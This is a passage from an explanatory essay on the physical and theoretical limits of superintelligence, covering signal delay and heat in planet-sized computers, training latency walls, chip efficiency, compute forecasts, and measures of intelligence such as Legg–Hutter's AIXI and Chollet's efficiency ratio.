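Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of computers as large as planets and stars, uses a simple measure of this problem:

*S* = size of the system / (signal speed × time per step)

*S* is roughly the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres across, its signals travel at around 100 metres a second, and a step takes about a millisecond, so *S* is about 1. For a machine 1,500 km wide that runs at a billion steps a second, *S* is five million.

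The table shows how wide a machine can be if light has to cross it within one step.

| Steps a second | Greatest width |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 | 300 km |
| 1 billion | 30 cm |
| 1 trillion | 0.3 mm |

The first row is roughly the speed of human thought. The mind as a whole takes a tenth of a second or more to respond, so Sandberg estimates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be up to 30,000 km across before light delays slowed it down.

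A faster mind has to be smaller because signals take time to cross it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that digital minds could think 10,000 times faster than people on 2025 hardware, even if a machine needed a thousand transistor flips in a row to pass on each neural spike. That estimate leaves out the computation that decides whether a neuron fires and the time that signals take to travel. The greatest width a mind can have falls from 30,000 km at human speed to 3 km at 10,000 times that speed and 30 metres at a million times.

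*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines how the world would look to a mind running 10,000 times faster than ours. He says a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet, although a fall of one metre would actually seem to last about 75 minutes. Signals from distant parts of such a mind would also seem slow to it. If a reply from the far side took 10 milliseconds, the wait would feel like 100 seconds.

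A large, fast mind would therefore have to consist of parts that do most of their work separately. Sandberg points out that the human brain already works this way to some extent. Local systems handle most perception and movement quickly, and slower systems that involve more of the brain step in to direct them. A machine could have many more such layers. In a later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg adds that the top layer could be very slow. The universe might move at a convenient speed for a civilisation of fast minds, even though it would seem frozen to each member.

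Whether such a machine is one mind or many is partly a matter of definition, but its strengths would be closer to those of Bostrom's collective superintelligence. Extra size would help it explore a million possible designs at once, but would do little for a single chain of reasoning, which would run fastest in one small region.

### Why dense machines overheat

Packing the parts close together shortens signal delays but makes it harder to remove heat. A machine produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. If its width doubles, it produces eight times as much heat but has only four times as much surface.

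The largest possible radius is easy to calculate for a solid ball in empty space that cools only by radiating heat. If every cubic metre produces *P* watts, a ball of radius *R* produces 4π*R*<sup>3</sup>*P*/3 watts. A surface at temperature *T* radiates at most σ*T*<sup>4</sup> watts per square metre, where σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. Setting heat produced equal to heat lost gives

*R* = 3σ*T*<sup>4</sup>/*P*

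*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies this formula at 3,600 K, where even the toughest ordinary materials melt. The last column of the table shows the same calculation at 373 K, the boiling point of water and about as hot as current chips can run.

| Heat produced | Greatest radius at 3,600 K | Greatest radius at 373 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts per cm³, similar to a computer chip | 29 cm | 0.03 mm |
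| 0.014 watts per cm³, similar to a human brain | 2 km | 23 cm |
| 10 watts per m³ | 2,900 km | 330 metres |

A planet-sized machine that cooled in this way could produce only a few watts per cubic metre, even if it were close to melting.

Pumping coolant through the machine helps remove heat, but the pipes take up space. Each extra layer of computing material needs more pipes through all the layers outside it, so in a large machine the volume left for computing grows only with the square of the radius, not the cube. In the post's example, which uses a proposed type of circuit called quantum-dot logic, less than 1% of a ball one kilometre in radius would be left for computing.

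Running the circuits more slowly is more effective. As with the reversible circuits described earlier, the heat these circuits produce each second falls with the square of their speed. At 3% of full speed they produce about a thousandth of the heat, and the share of the ball available for computing rises to 86%. Without pipes, the largest possible ball would grow from a radius of 470 metres to 470 km. It would have a billion times the volume, so even with each part running at 3% of full speed, it could do about 30 million times as much computing per second.

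Slowing down also makes delays shorter relative to each step. At 3% speed, a part can be about 30 times as wide and still exchange signals across its width within one step. But the whole machine becomes a thousand times as wide, so it has more separate parts than before. The most powerful machine overall would be large, cool, slow and loosely connected, which is not the best design for a single fast mind.

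### A computer the size of a planet

One of Sandberg's hypothetical designs for large artificial minds, called Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 km. Gravity would prevent it from being much larger, because the pressure at the centre of a solid diamond ball would start to break its chemical bonds at a radius of about 9,760 km.

Zeus is a planet-sized machine made of processors 0.3 mm wide, the farthest light can travel in one of their trillionth-of-a-second steps. Each processor has about 100 connections, and only one in a hundred of these goes to a distant part of the machine. Even so, the long connections take up about 2,200 times as much space as the processors. All the processors would fit in an outer layer 1,350 metres thick, and wiring would fill the rest of the planet. Long connections also take up much of the space in large brains.

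The total computing power is uncertain. Sandberg gives 5 × 10<sup>37</sup> processors, but at the stated size only about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> would fit in the layer. If each performed a trillion steps a second, the total would be about 5 × 10<sup>40</sup> steps a second, not the 10<sup>49</sup> in the study.

Zeus runs at 4 K, barely warmer than space, so it can radiate only about ten gigawatts. By Landauer's limit, that is enough to erase at most 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> bits a second. On the corrected count, Zeus could erase only one bit for every 200 million steps, so nearly all its computing would have to be reversible.

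Another design, Uranos, is a swarm of computers and solar collectors orbiting a star at the Earth's distance from the Sun.

| | Zeus | Uranos |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay between distant parts | 0.04 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Temperature | 4 K | 395 K |
| Power | 10<sup>10</sup> watts | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> watts |
| Bits it can erase per second | 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>45</sup> |

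Uranos can erase about 30 trillion times as many bits a second because it is spread out enough to get rid of its heat, but signals take 11 minutes to travel between its parts.

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a message to an internet mailing list, argued that a computer the size of Jupiter would melt if it used a star's whole output. A ball of that size radiating as much power as the Sun would have a surface temperature of about 18,000 K, three times the Sun's. Bradbury added that pumping coolant through such a large machine would waste most of its energy through friction. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) instead proposes a machine built around a star, which would use all of the star's roughly 10<sup>26</sup> watts.

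In *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, Scharf and Witkowski (2023) contrast a computer around a star with the human brain. The computer has plenty of energy but faces long signal delays and losses in converting starlight into useful power, while the brain has very little energy but its parts are close together.

Lower temperatures make the conflict worse. Erasing a bit takes less energy in a colder machine, but a colder machine needs a larger surface to radiate the same power. Sandberg calculated that a shell around the Sun would erase the most bits per second at about 6 K. At that temperature, the shell would have to be so large that sunlight would take 26 days to reach it.

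### How delay limits the training of AI models

Delay is also starting to matter for today's machines. A language model learns in a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers can spread the work of one batch, or of one of the model's layers, over thousands of chips, but the text still has to pass through the layers in order, and each step has to finish before the next can start.

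Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run on a cluster of H100s could be under these conditions. Above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, chips spend more and more time waiting for data. Above about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, the run can't finish in time however many chips the developer adds. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, describes this "latency wall" as a sort of speed limit.

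The higher threshold follows from a short calculation:

1. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications in a row for each step. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to exchange results, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
3. If each batch contains four million tokens, the model can train on about 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
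4. By a common rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which allows about 4.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or roughly 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in total.

The limit is proportional to the square of each of three things: the batch size, the training time and the speed of each multiplication. A six-month run could therefore be four times as large as a three-month one. Cutting the time per multiplication from 9 microseconds to 0.9 would raise the limit a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology could do better than that. The speed of light isn't yet the main obstacle, since light travels 2.7 km in 9 microseconds. In 0.9 microseconds it travels only 270 metres, so the size of the building would start to matter.

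Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the thresholds are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. Faster connections already on sale in 2024 could raise the lower threshold to about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. A training run of that size would have cost over a trillion dollars at that year's rental prices, so funding might limit training before the threshold does.

Better training methods could raise both thresholds much further. Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they stop helping the model learn faster. Nobody knows exactly how that size grows as models improve. On the most optimistic assumptions, chips would stay busy in training runs of up to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, and the latency wall would move to 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. A run of that size would take more energy than the world uses in a year. Models with fewer but wider layers would also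 help, though they might learn less well.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected that, if growth continued at a similar rate, developers would reach the lower threshold around 2027 and the latency wall around 2031.

All this applies to a single training run. Once a model is trained, developers can run millions of copies, and the latency wall doesn't limit how many because the copies hardly need to communicate. Signal delay therefore mainly limits how quickly one model can learn.

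### How much more efficient chips can become

The amount of computing also depends on how much a chip can do with each joule. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present processors. Most of a chip's energy goes into switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage<sup>2</sup>)

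Capacitance is a measure of how much charge a wire takes up. Ho and colleagues used published research and data on existing chips to choose a range for each quantity in an ideal future chip:

| Quantity | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules | 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Average length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
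| Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> farads | 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> farads |
| Voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The typical result was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much circuitry, which lowers the figure to 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule, so chips could become about 207 times more efficient.

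The arithmetic is careful, but the ranges depend on judgement. One standard deviation is a factor of about five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimated limit also applies to only one chip technology, and excludes reversible computing, light-based connections, carbon nanotubes and chips that compute inside their memory.

Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of graphics processors, the type of chip used for most AI, had doubled about every 2.7 years. If that trend has continued since the H100 came out in 2022, the best chips in 2026 should be nearly three times as efficient, with about a 70-fold improvement still possible. At that rate, chips would reach the limit in the 2040s. New chips also perform more computation partly because they use more power. The H100 uses 700 watts, while Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*,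 say a modern graphics processor uses more than 1,000.

In 2023, electricity was a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 chip sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. But if chips keep getting cheaper and efficiency stops improving, electricity will eventually determine how much computing people can afford.

### Forethought's estimates, line by line

In March 2025, Forethought combined estimates like these into the total of 23 orders of magnitude mentioned at the start. Adding the Sun's whole output raises the total to 32.

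| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | Mostly guesses |
| Better chips with present technology | 2 | Ho and colleagues' calculation, from judged ranges |
| Better chips near the Landauer limit | 6, including the 2 above | A calculated limit, but a guess that chips can get close to it |
| More power on Earth | 5 | A guess about AI's share and an estimate of available sunlight |
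| The whole output of the Sun | 9 more | Calculated from the Sun's output |

For software, Forethought started with GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, and assumed that training it would take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, extrapolating from the growth between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If GPT-6 got as much out of each operation as a brain does, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a human lifetime of learning, which takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because people are far from ideal learners. They spend little of their time on focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and evolution designed their brains by blind search. Forethought used the middle of the resulting range of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude.

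Every step in this estimate could be wrong by a large factor. If the model took only 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, for example, the same reasoning would give 10 orders of magnitude instead of 12. But the estimate covers only training efficiency, and better ways of running a trained model could add to it.

**Chips.** Forethought used Landauer's limit to calculate a maximum of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per joule at room temperature, assuming ten bit erasures per FLOP, as in the earlier estimate for the brain. It assumed that present chips manage about 10<sup>13</sup>, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude below the maximum. The H100 manages closer to 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> with 8-bit numbers, which would make the gap seven orders of magnitude.

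Real chips may not reach the Landauer limit, because reliable bits need extra energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that they need one or two orders of magnitude more than the limit. Unless engineers find a way to recover that extra energy, the gain would be closer to five orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could raise it above seven.

Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and guessed that this share could rise a hundredfold, to 10–30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Multiplying 100 by 3,000 gives a factor of 300,000, or a little over five orders of magnitude.

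The figure of 3,000 is close to a physical maximum. The world uses energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts, and 3,000 times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Solar panels turn only part of the light they receive into electricity, so they would have to cover most of the planet. Capturing 1% of the sunlight would provide about 90 times present energy use and reduce the estimate from five orders of magnitude to about four.

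The estimate of AI's starting share is also out of date. That share was about 3 to 10 gigawatts, and companies now plan single data centres on the scale of a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, identifies SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest. Growth since the estimate has used up part of the hundredfold increase. If AI's share had reached 1%, for example, it could grow only another 30-fold before reaching 30%.

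The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, nearly seven billion times Forethought's maximum for the Earth. After losses in the collectors, a fair estimate of the power available is nine orders of magnitude more than that maximum, assuming the collectors could be built.

These gains multiply the total amount of computing, but one mind might not be able to use it all. Six orders of magnitude from chips and five from power on Earth would increase a training run from 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>40</sup> FLOP, well beyond even the most optimistic latency wall of 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP. Developers would have to train many models separately, allow much more time or find a method with fewer sequential steps. If the computers were spread around the Sun, an exchange between distant parts would take many minutes.

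### Waste heat on Earth

Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Zhu and Zhu argue in a speculative essay that the Earth's ability to shed this heat will become the main limit on AI within decades. They distinguish solar panels and wind turbines, which redirect energy that the Sun already delivers, from fossil fuels and nuclear power, which add new heat.

The Earth radiates about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so by a rough calculation, 1% more heat would raise the Earth's temperature by about a quarter of 1%, or 0.6°C. The heat from the world's present energy use adds about 0.01°C, far less than greenhouse gases do. Energy use would have to grow about a hundredfold to add 1°C.

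If AI's power use grew by Forethought's factor of 300,000, it would reach between 1 and 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts. Generating that much power with nuclear plants would warm the Earth by about 0.5 to 1.6°C, and feedbacks such as melting ice would probably increase this. Waste heat is therefore no obstacle to the next few orders of magnitude of growth, but without solar power it becomes a serious obstacle at about the level Forethought treats as the Earth's maximum. Solar power would not avoid the problem entirely, because dark panels absorb light that bright ground would have reflected.

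Moving data centres into orbit would keep their heat away from the Earth. Zhu and Zhu warn that computers are hard to cool in space, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A radiator at 300 K gives off about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 2.2 km² of radiating surface. Launching the data centre would also release heat on Earth, so it would have to run long enough to offset that heat.

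## Whether more computation gives more intelligence

Forethought forecasts 23 extra orders of magnitude of computation. How much intelligence this would add depends on how we measure intelligence and how much room for improvement each task leaves. Legg and Hutter's measure has a maximum that no real machine can reach. The AI researcher François Chollet uses a different measure and thinks people are already close to its maximum.

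### The Legg–Hutter score, term by term

Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

Here π is the agent, and *E* contains every environment that a computer program can describe. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.

*V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment. This total is finite because the rewards in any environment can't add up to more than 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player wins by guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

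*K*(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. Perfect success in the second therefore adds about as much to the score as 0.1% success in the first.

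Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth.

The score depends so heavily on breadth that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would do very badly. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would beat it, because the program would have some success in a vast number of simple environments. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would do. Much of the human brain is specialised for our own senses, so they think people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

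### AIXI, the highest scorer by definition

The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It chooses each action in four steps:

1. Start with every computable environment as a possibility, and give each one the weight 2<sup>−*K*</sup>.
2. After each observation, raise the weight of the environments that predicted it and lower the rest.
3. Work out the expected reward of every possible plan, averaged over all the environments by weight.
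4. Take the first action of the best plan, then repeat from step 2.

The average in step 3 is the same one that defines the score, so no agent can score higher than AIXI. The weights add up to no more than 1, and so do the rewards in each environment, so AIXI can't score above 1. Intelligence in this sense therefore has a maximum that better hardware can't raise.

This doesn't tell us how far people are from the maximum. A small gap in score could also mean a large gap in ability. Science and engineering are complex environments with tiny weights, so an agent could go from failing at them to mastering them with hardly any change in its score.

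AIXI is the best agent on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. An intelligent player soon learns to say yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and survive.

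No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can work out *K* for every environment. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem. To be sure of having the shortest program for something, we would need to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify all the ones that do. The *speed prior* avoids this problem by favouring environments that a computer can simulate quickly instead of those with short descriptions. A computer can run the resulting agent, but the agent is still not practical.

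Every real machine has limited time and memory, so the physical limit on intelligence must be below AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms that approximate AIXI are guaranteed to improve with more computation. In that sense, more computation can always give more intelligence. But the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation to improve their scores steadily.

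### Why the score depends on the choice of computer

A program's length depends on the *reference machine* that runs it. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine makes little difference to *K*. A program that translates one machine's language into another's has a fixed length, so changing machines adds at most that length to every description. They admit that it could change the ranking of agents, but expect the effect to be small for simple reference machines.

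The effect can be enormous for other reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with any policy an agent might follow, however foolish, and choose a reference machine that gives a very high weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it.

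Suppose this environment has a hundred times the weight of all the others together. AIXI then assigns a 99% probability to losing all future reward if it disobeys. The expected reward from disobeying is at most about 1% of the maximum, so AIXI obeys as long as the expected reward from following the policy is higher than that. Obeying never tests the threat, so AIXI never learns that the threat is false.

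Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". With a suitable reference machine, almost any policy can score close to the maximum while the original AIXI scores close to the minimum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a badly chosen weighting can stop AIXI from ever learning to act well.

The reference machines are contrived, and an agent that explores more than AIXI does can escape some of these traps. But we still can't use the score to determine how close people are to the maximum, because the result depends on which environments we treat as simple.

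### Limits that more computation can and cannot move

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit on any superintelligent AI. The table adds whether more computation would help with each.

| Limit | Example | Does more computation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't travel faster than light | No, because these limits apply to computation itself |
| Real time | An experiment on a living animal takes months | Only if a simulation can replace the experiment |
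| Building things | A factory takes time, energy and materials | Partly, through better plans |
| Ignorance | Instruments have finite precision | Partly, by learning more from the same data |
| Complexity | The work grows exponentially with the size of the problem | A little, but better methods help more |
| Logic | No program can solve the halting problem | No |

None of these limits is obviously connected to the human level of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues judge that AI is unlikely to level off at that level, mainly because it has advantages that grow with computing power. A language model can already read several books in seconds. Developers can copy a digital mind with everything it has learned, give it more working memory, and let thousands of copies share what each finds out.

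The judgement is easier to defend because it includes groups of AI systems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, because chips improve 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold. Ten years at that rate would increase effective compute ten-billion-fold, so for every copy of an AI system that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. Such a group could be superintelligent even if each system levelled off near the human level, so the judgement could still be right in that case.

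By their standard, a superintelligent system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

Nobody knows how much a ten-billion-fold increase in computation would improve a single system. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, the increase would raise intelligence by ten equal steps, one for each factor of ten. The essay objects that the rule needs a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody has shown such a scale exists. Haier made the same objection about IQ.

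A result from December 2024 shows that the gain from more computation can look small or large depending on how it is measured. OpenAI tested its model o3 on ARC, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. On the 400 public puzzles, using about 172 times as much computation raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%. The programmer Simon Willison estimated that this raised the cost of the run from $6,677 to about $1.1 million. The extra computation cut the share of puzzles that o3 got wrong by about half, from 17.2% to 8.5%, though the score rose by only about 9 percentage points.

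### Chollet's conversion ratio

Chollet, who designed ARC, thinks intelligence has an upper limit. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. He believes human intelligence is already close to that limit. He counts speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate advantages, most of which people can get from tools.

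The ratio comes from his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In simplified form, it is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill gained × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

A learner scores highly if it becomes skilled at unfamiliar tasks with little practice and little built-in knowledge. A program that has practised a game a billion times may play it perfectly and still score low, because it needed so much practice.

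A simple guessing problem shows why such a ratio has a maximum. If a thousand rules are equally likely and each yes-or-no observation rules out at best half of those remaining, nobody can be sure of finding the right rule in fewer than ten observations. If someone needs twelve, a mind a million times larger could save at most two.

The ratio leaves out computation, time and energy. Legg and Hutter also leave these out, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they measure what an agent achieves, while Chollet measures how little it needs in order to learn. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) proposes treating capability and efficiency separately, because a system can be highly capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow.

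Computation and intelligence are still connected. In Djordjevic's toy example, one agent learns the rule behind a task and another memorises every case, including details that don't matter. Both score perfectly in training. Across a thousand environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the agent that learned the rule scores 1.00 and the one that memorised scores 0.54.

### Are people near the optimum?

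People need far less data than current AI models do. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. The leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Making the models bigger would not close this gap. In 2022, Google DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to the errors of language models of different sizes:

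error = constant + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training data. When a developer balances the two as efficiently as possible, the parameter term is about 0.8 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.8 times as large without increasing the total error. This would reduce the data needed by a factor of about eight, which is far less than a factor of 50,000. People therefore seem to learn in a different way from these models, not just with a larger version of the same machinery.

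According to the podcast, evolution may have found good ways to learn, but it can't have stored as much knowledge in the human genome as a leading model stores in its parameters. The genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the model's parameters fill terabytes. This answers the objection that evolution has already trained the human brain. Chollet's ratio allows for inherited knowledge in any case, because it includes prior knowledge as well as experience.

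People have also done better than AI models on new kinds of puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to discover while playing. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the best models scored below 1% when the test came out in spring 2026. Models have improved quickly since then, so the score mainly shows how poorly they handled unfamiliar puzzles at that time.

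All this evidence compares people with machines, but Chollet's claim compares people with the best possible learner. In theory that learner is *Solomonoff induction*, the method AIXI uses to make predictions, which no computer can run. A person could learn from 50,000 times less data than a language model and still be far less efficient than the best possible learner.

A team led by Hector Zenil at King's College London tested language models against an ideal predictor, which would predict everything in a sequence except what is truly random. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse than older ones. This suggests that a model can improve on other tests without getting closer to the ideal, but it doesn't show how close people are.

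### Problem types, working memory and speed

Towell agrees with Chollet that people learn efficiently, but argues that they do so only for certain kinds of problem. He relies on the *no free lunch* theorem, by which all algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so an algorithm that is better at some problems must be worse at others. Human minds evolved to keep track of a handful of people, landmarks or steps in making a tool, so Towell expects them to be poor at problems with hundreds of interacting parts.

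The theorem proves less than this. It assumes that every possible problem is equally likely, including those with no pattern at all, and the real world is far more orderly. If simpler problems are more likely, as in the Legg–Hutter score, some algorithms are better overall. But Towell is right that "optimal" has no meaning until we specify which problems count and how much each one counts.

His second objection is that working memory holds only about seven items at once. A person can write down 500 variables in a notebook but can still think about only a few at a time. There are about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose seven variables from 500, and Towell argues that some patterns would not show up in any group of seven. His example is protein folding, where thousands of parts affect one another. Scientists worked on it for decades before AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, learned to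 predict protein structures.

Some such patterns are still within our reach, though. Suppose 500 switches are on or off at random, and a lamp lights only if an even number of them are on. Knowing the positions of any seven switches, or even 499, would not help anyone predict the lamp. But a child with a pencil could work it out by checking all the switches one by one and noting whether the number on so far was odd or even. A small working memory is enough when someone knows the right procedure. The hard part is finding the procedure, and a mind that could take in more at once might find procedures that we would miss.

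Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is one of the tools that people use to extend their abilities. Genewein and colleagues point out that if tools count as part of human intelligence, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and letting it do the work. That definition alone would make it impossible for any machine to surpass us.

Speed raises a similar difficulty, because neither measure of intelligence counts it. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment take turns, so the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. A person who worked through the best approximation of AIXI by hand for a million years would earn the same score as a computer that ran it in a second. In the real world, diseases spread and competitors act while someone is still thinking. Much of the benefit of more computation is that it lets an agent finish in time.

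So machines could achieve far more than people do even if Chollet is right that people learn from examples almost as efficiently as possible. According to the same podcast, a model can be worth training even if it learns inefficiently, because developers train it once and then use it in billions of conversations.

### How much room a task leaves

More intelligence helps only where a task leaves room for a better result. Noughts and crosses leaves none, because a careful child can always force a draw. In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that draughts on an 8 × 8 board also ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions, far too many for a person to master. But even a machine at the physical limit on intelligence could not beat a program that plays draughts perfectly.

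Forecasting the weather has a different kind of limit. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors in measuring its present state keep growing. If errors double at a steady rate, a forecast stays useful for about

doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(largest acceptable error / initial error)

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only another 20 days. A cleverer forecaster with the same instruments could make better use of the data but could not recover details that nobody had measured.

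Elections and wars also depend partly on events that nobody can foresee. If the best machines only tied with the best human forecasters, that would not prove that intelligence has a ceiling at the human level, because both might already be forecasting almost as well as public information allows.

Hard search problems leave much room for improvement, though mostly through better methods. A classic example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The table compares two methods on a computer that does a billion steps a second. The first tries every route. The second, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, builds the best route from the best routes through smaller groups of cities.

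| Cities | Trying every route | Held and Karp's method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> years | 20 days |
| 60 | 2 × 10<sup>63</sup> years | 130,000 years |

For 40 cities, the better method helps more than any conceivable increase in computing power would. But the computation it needs still slightly more than doubles with each extra city, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only nine or ten more cities in the same time, as in the earlier puzzle of yes-or-no choices.

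These times are for methods that treat every set of cities alike. Many real cases have patterns that a program can use, and in 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points laid out on a computer chip. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that complexity limits often describe the worst case rather than the typical one.

We also can't easily tell when the methods have stopped improving. Computer scientists have long relied on the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which holds that the work needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Genewein and colleagues report that in 2026 AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of this hypothesis. If one of the refutations is correct, faster methods exist for many hard problems, though they might still be too slow to use.

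### Board games

Board games provide the cleanest measurements of how performance grows with computation. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained programs of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Over a wide range, ten times as much computation raised a program's Elo rating by about 500 points. Elo ratings predict results by the formula

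expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

where *D* is the difference between the two players' ratings. Doubling the computation was therefore worth about 150 points, enough to win about 70% of games against the weaker program. The gains stopped when the programs reached perfect play, which took more computation on larger boards.

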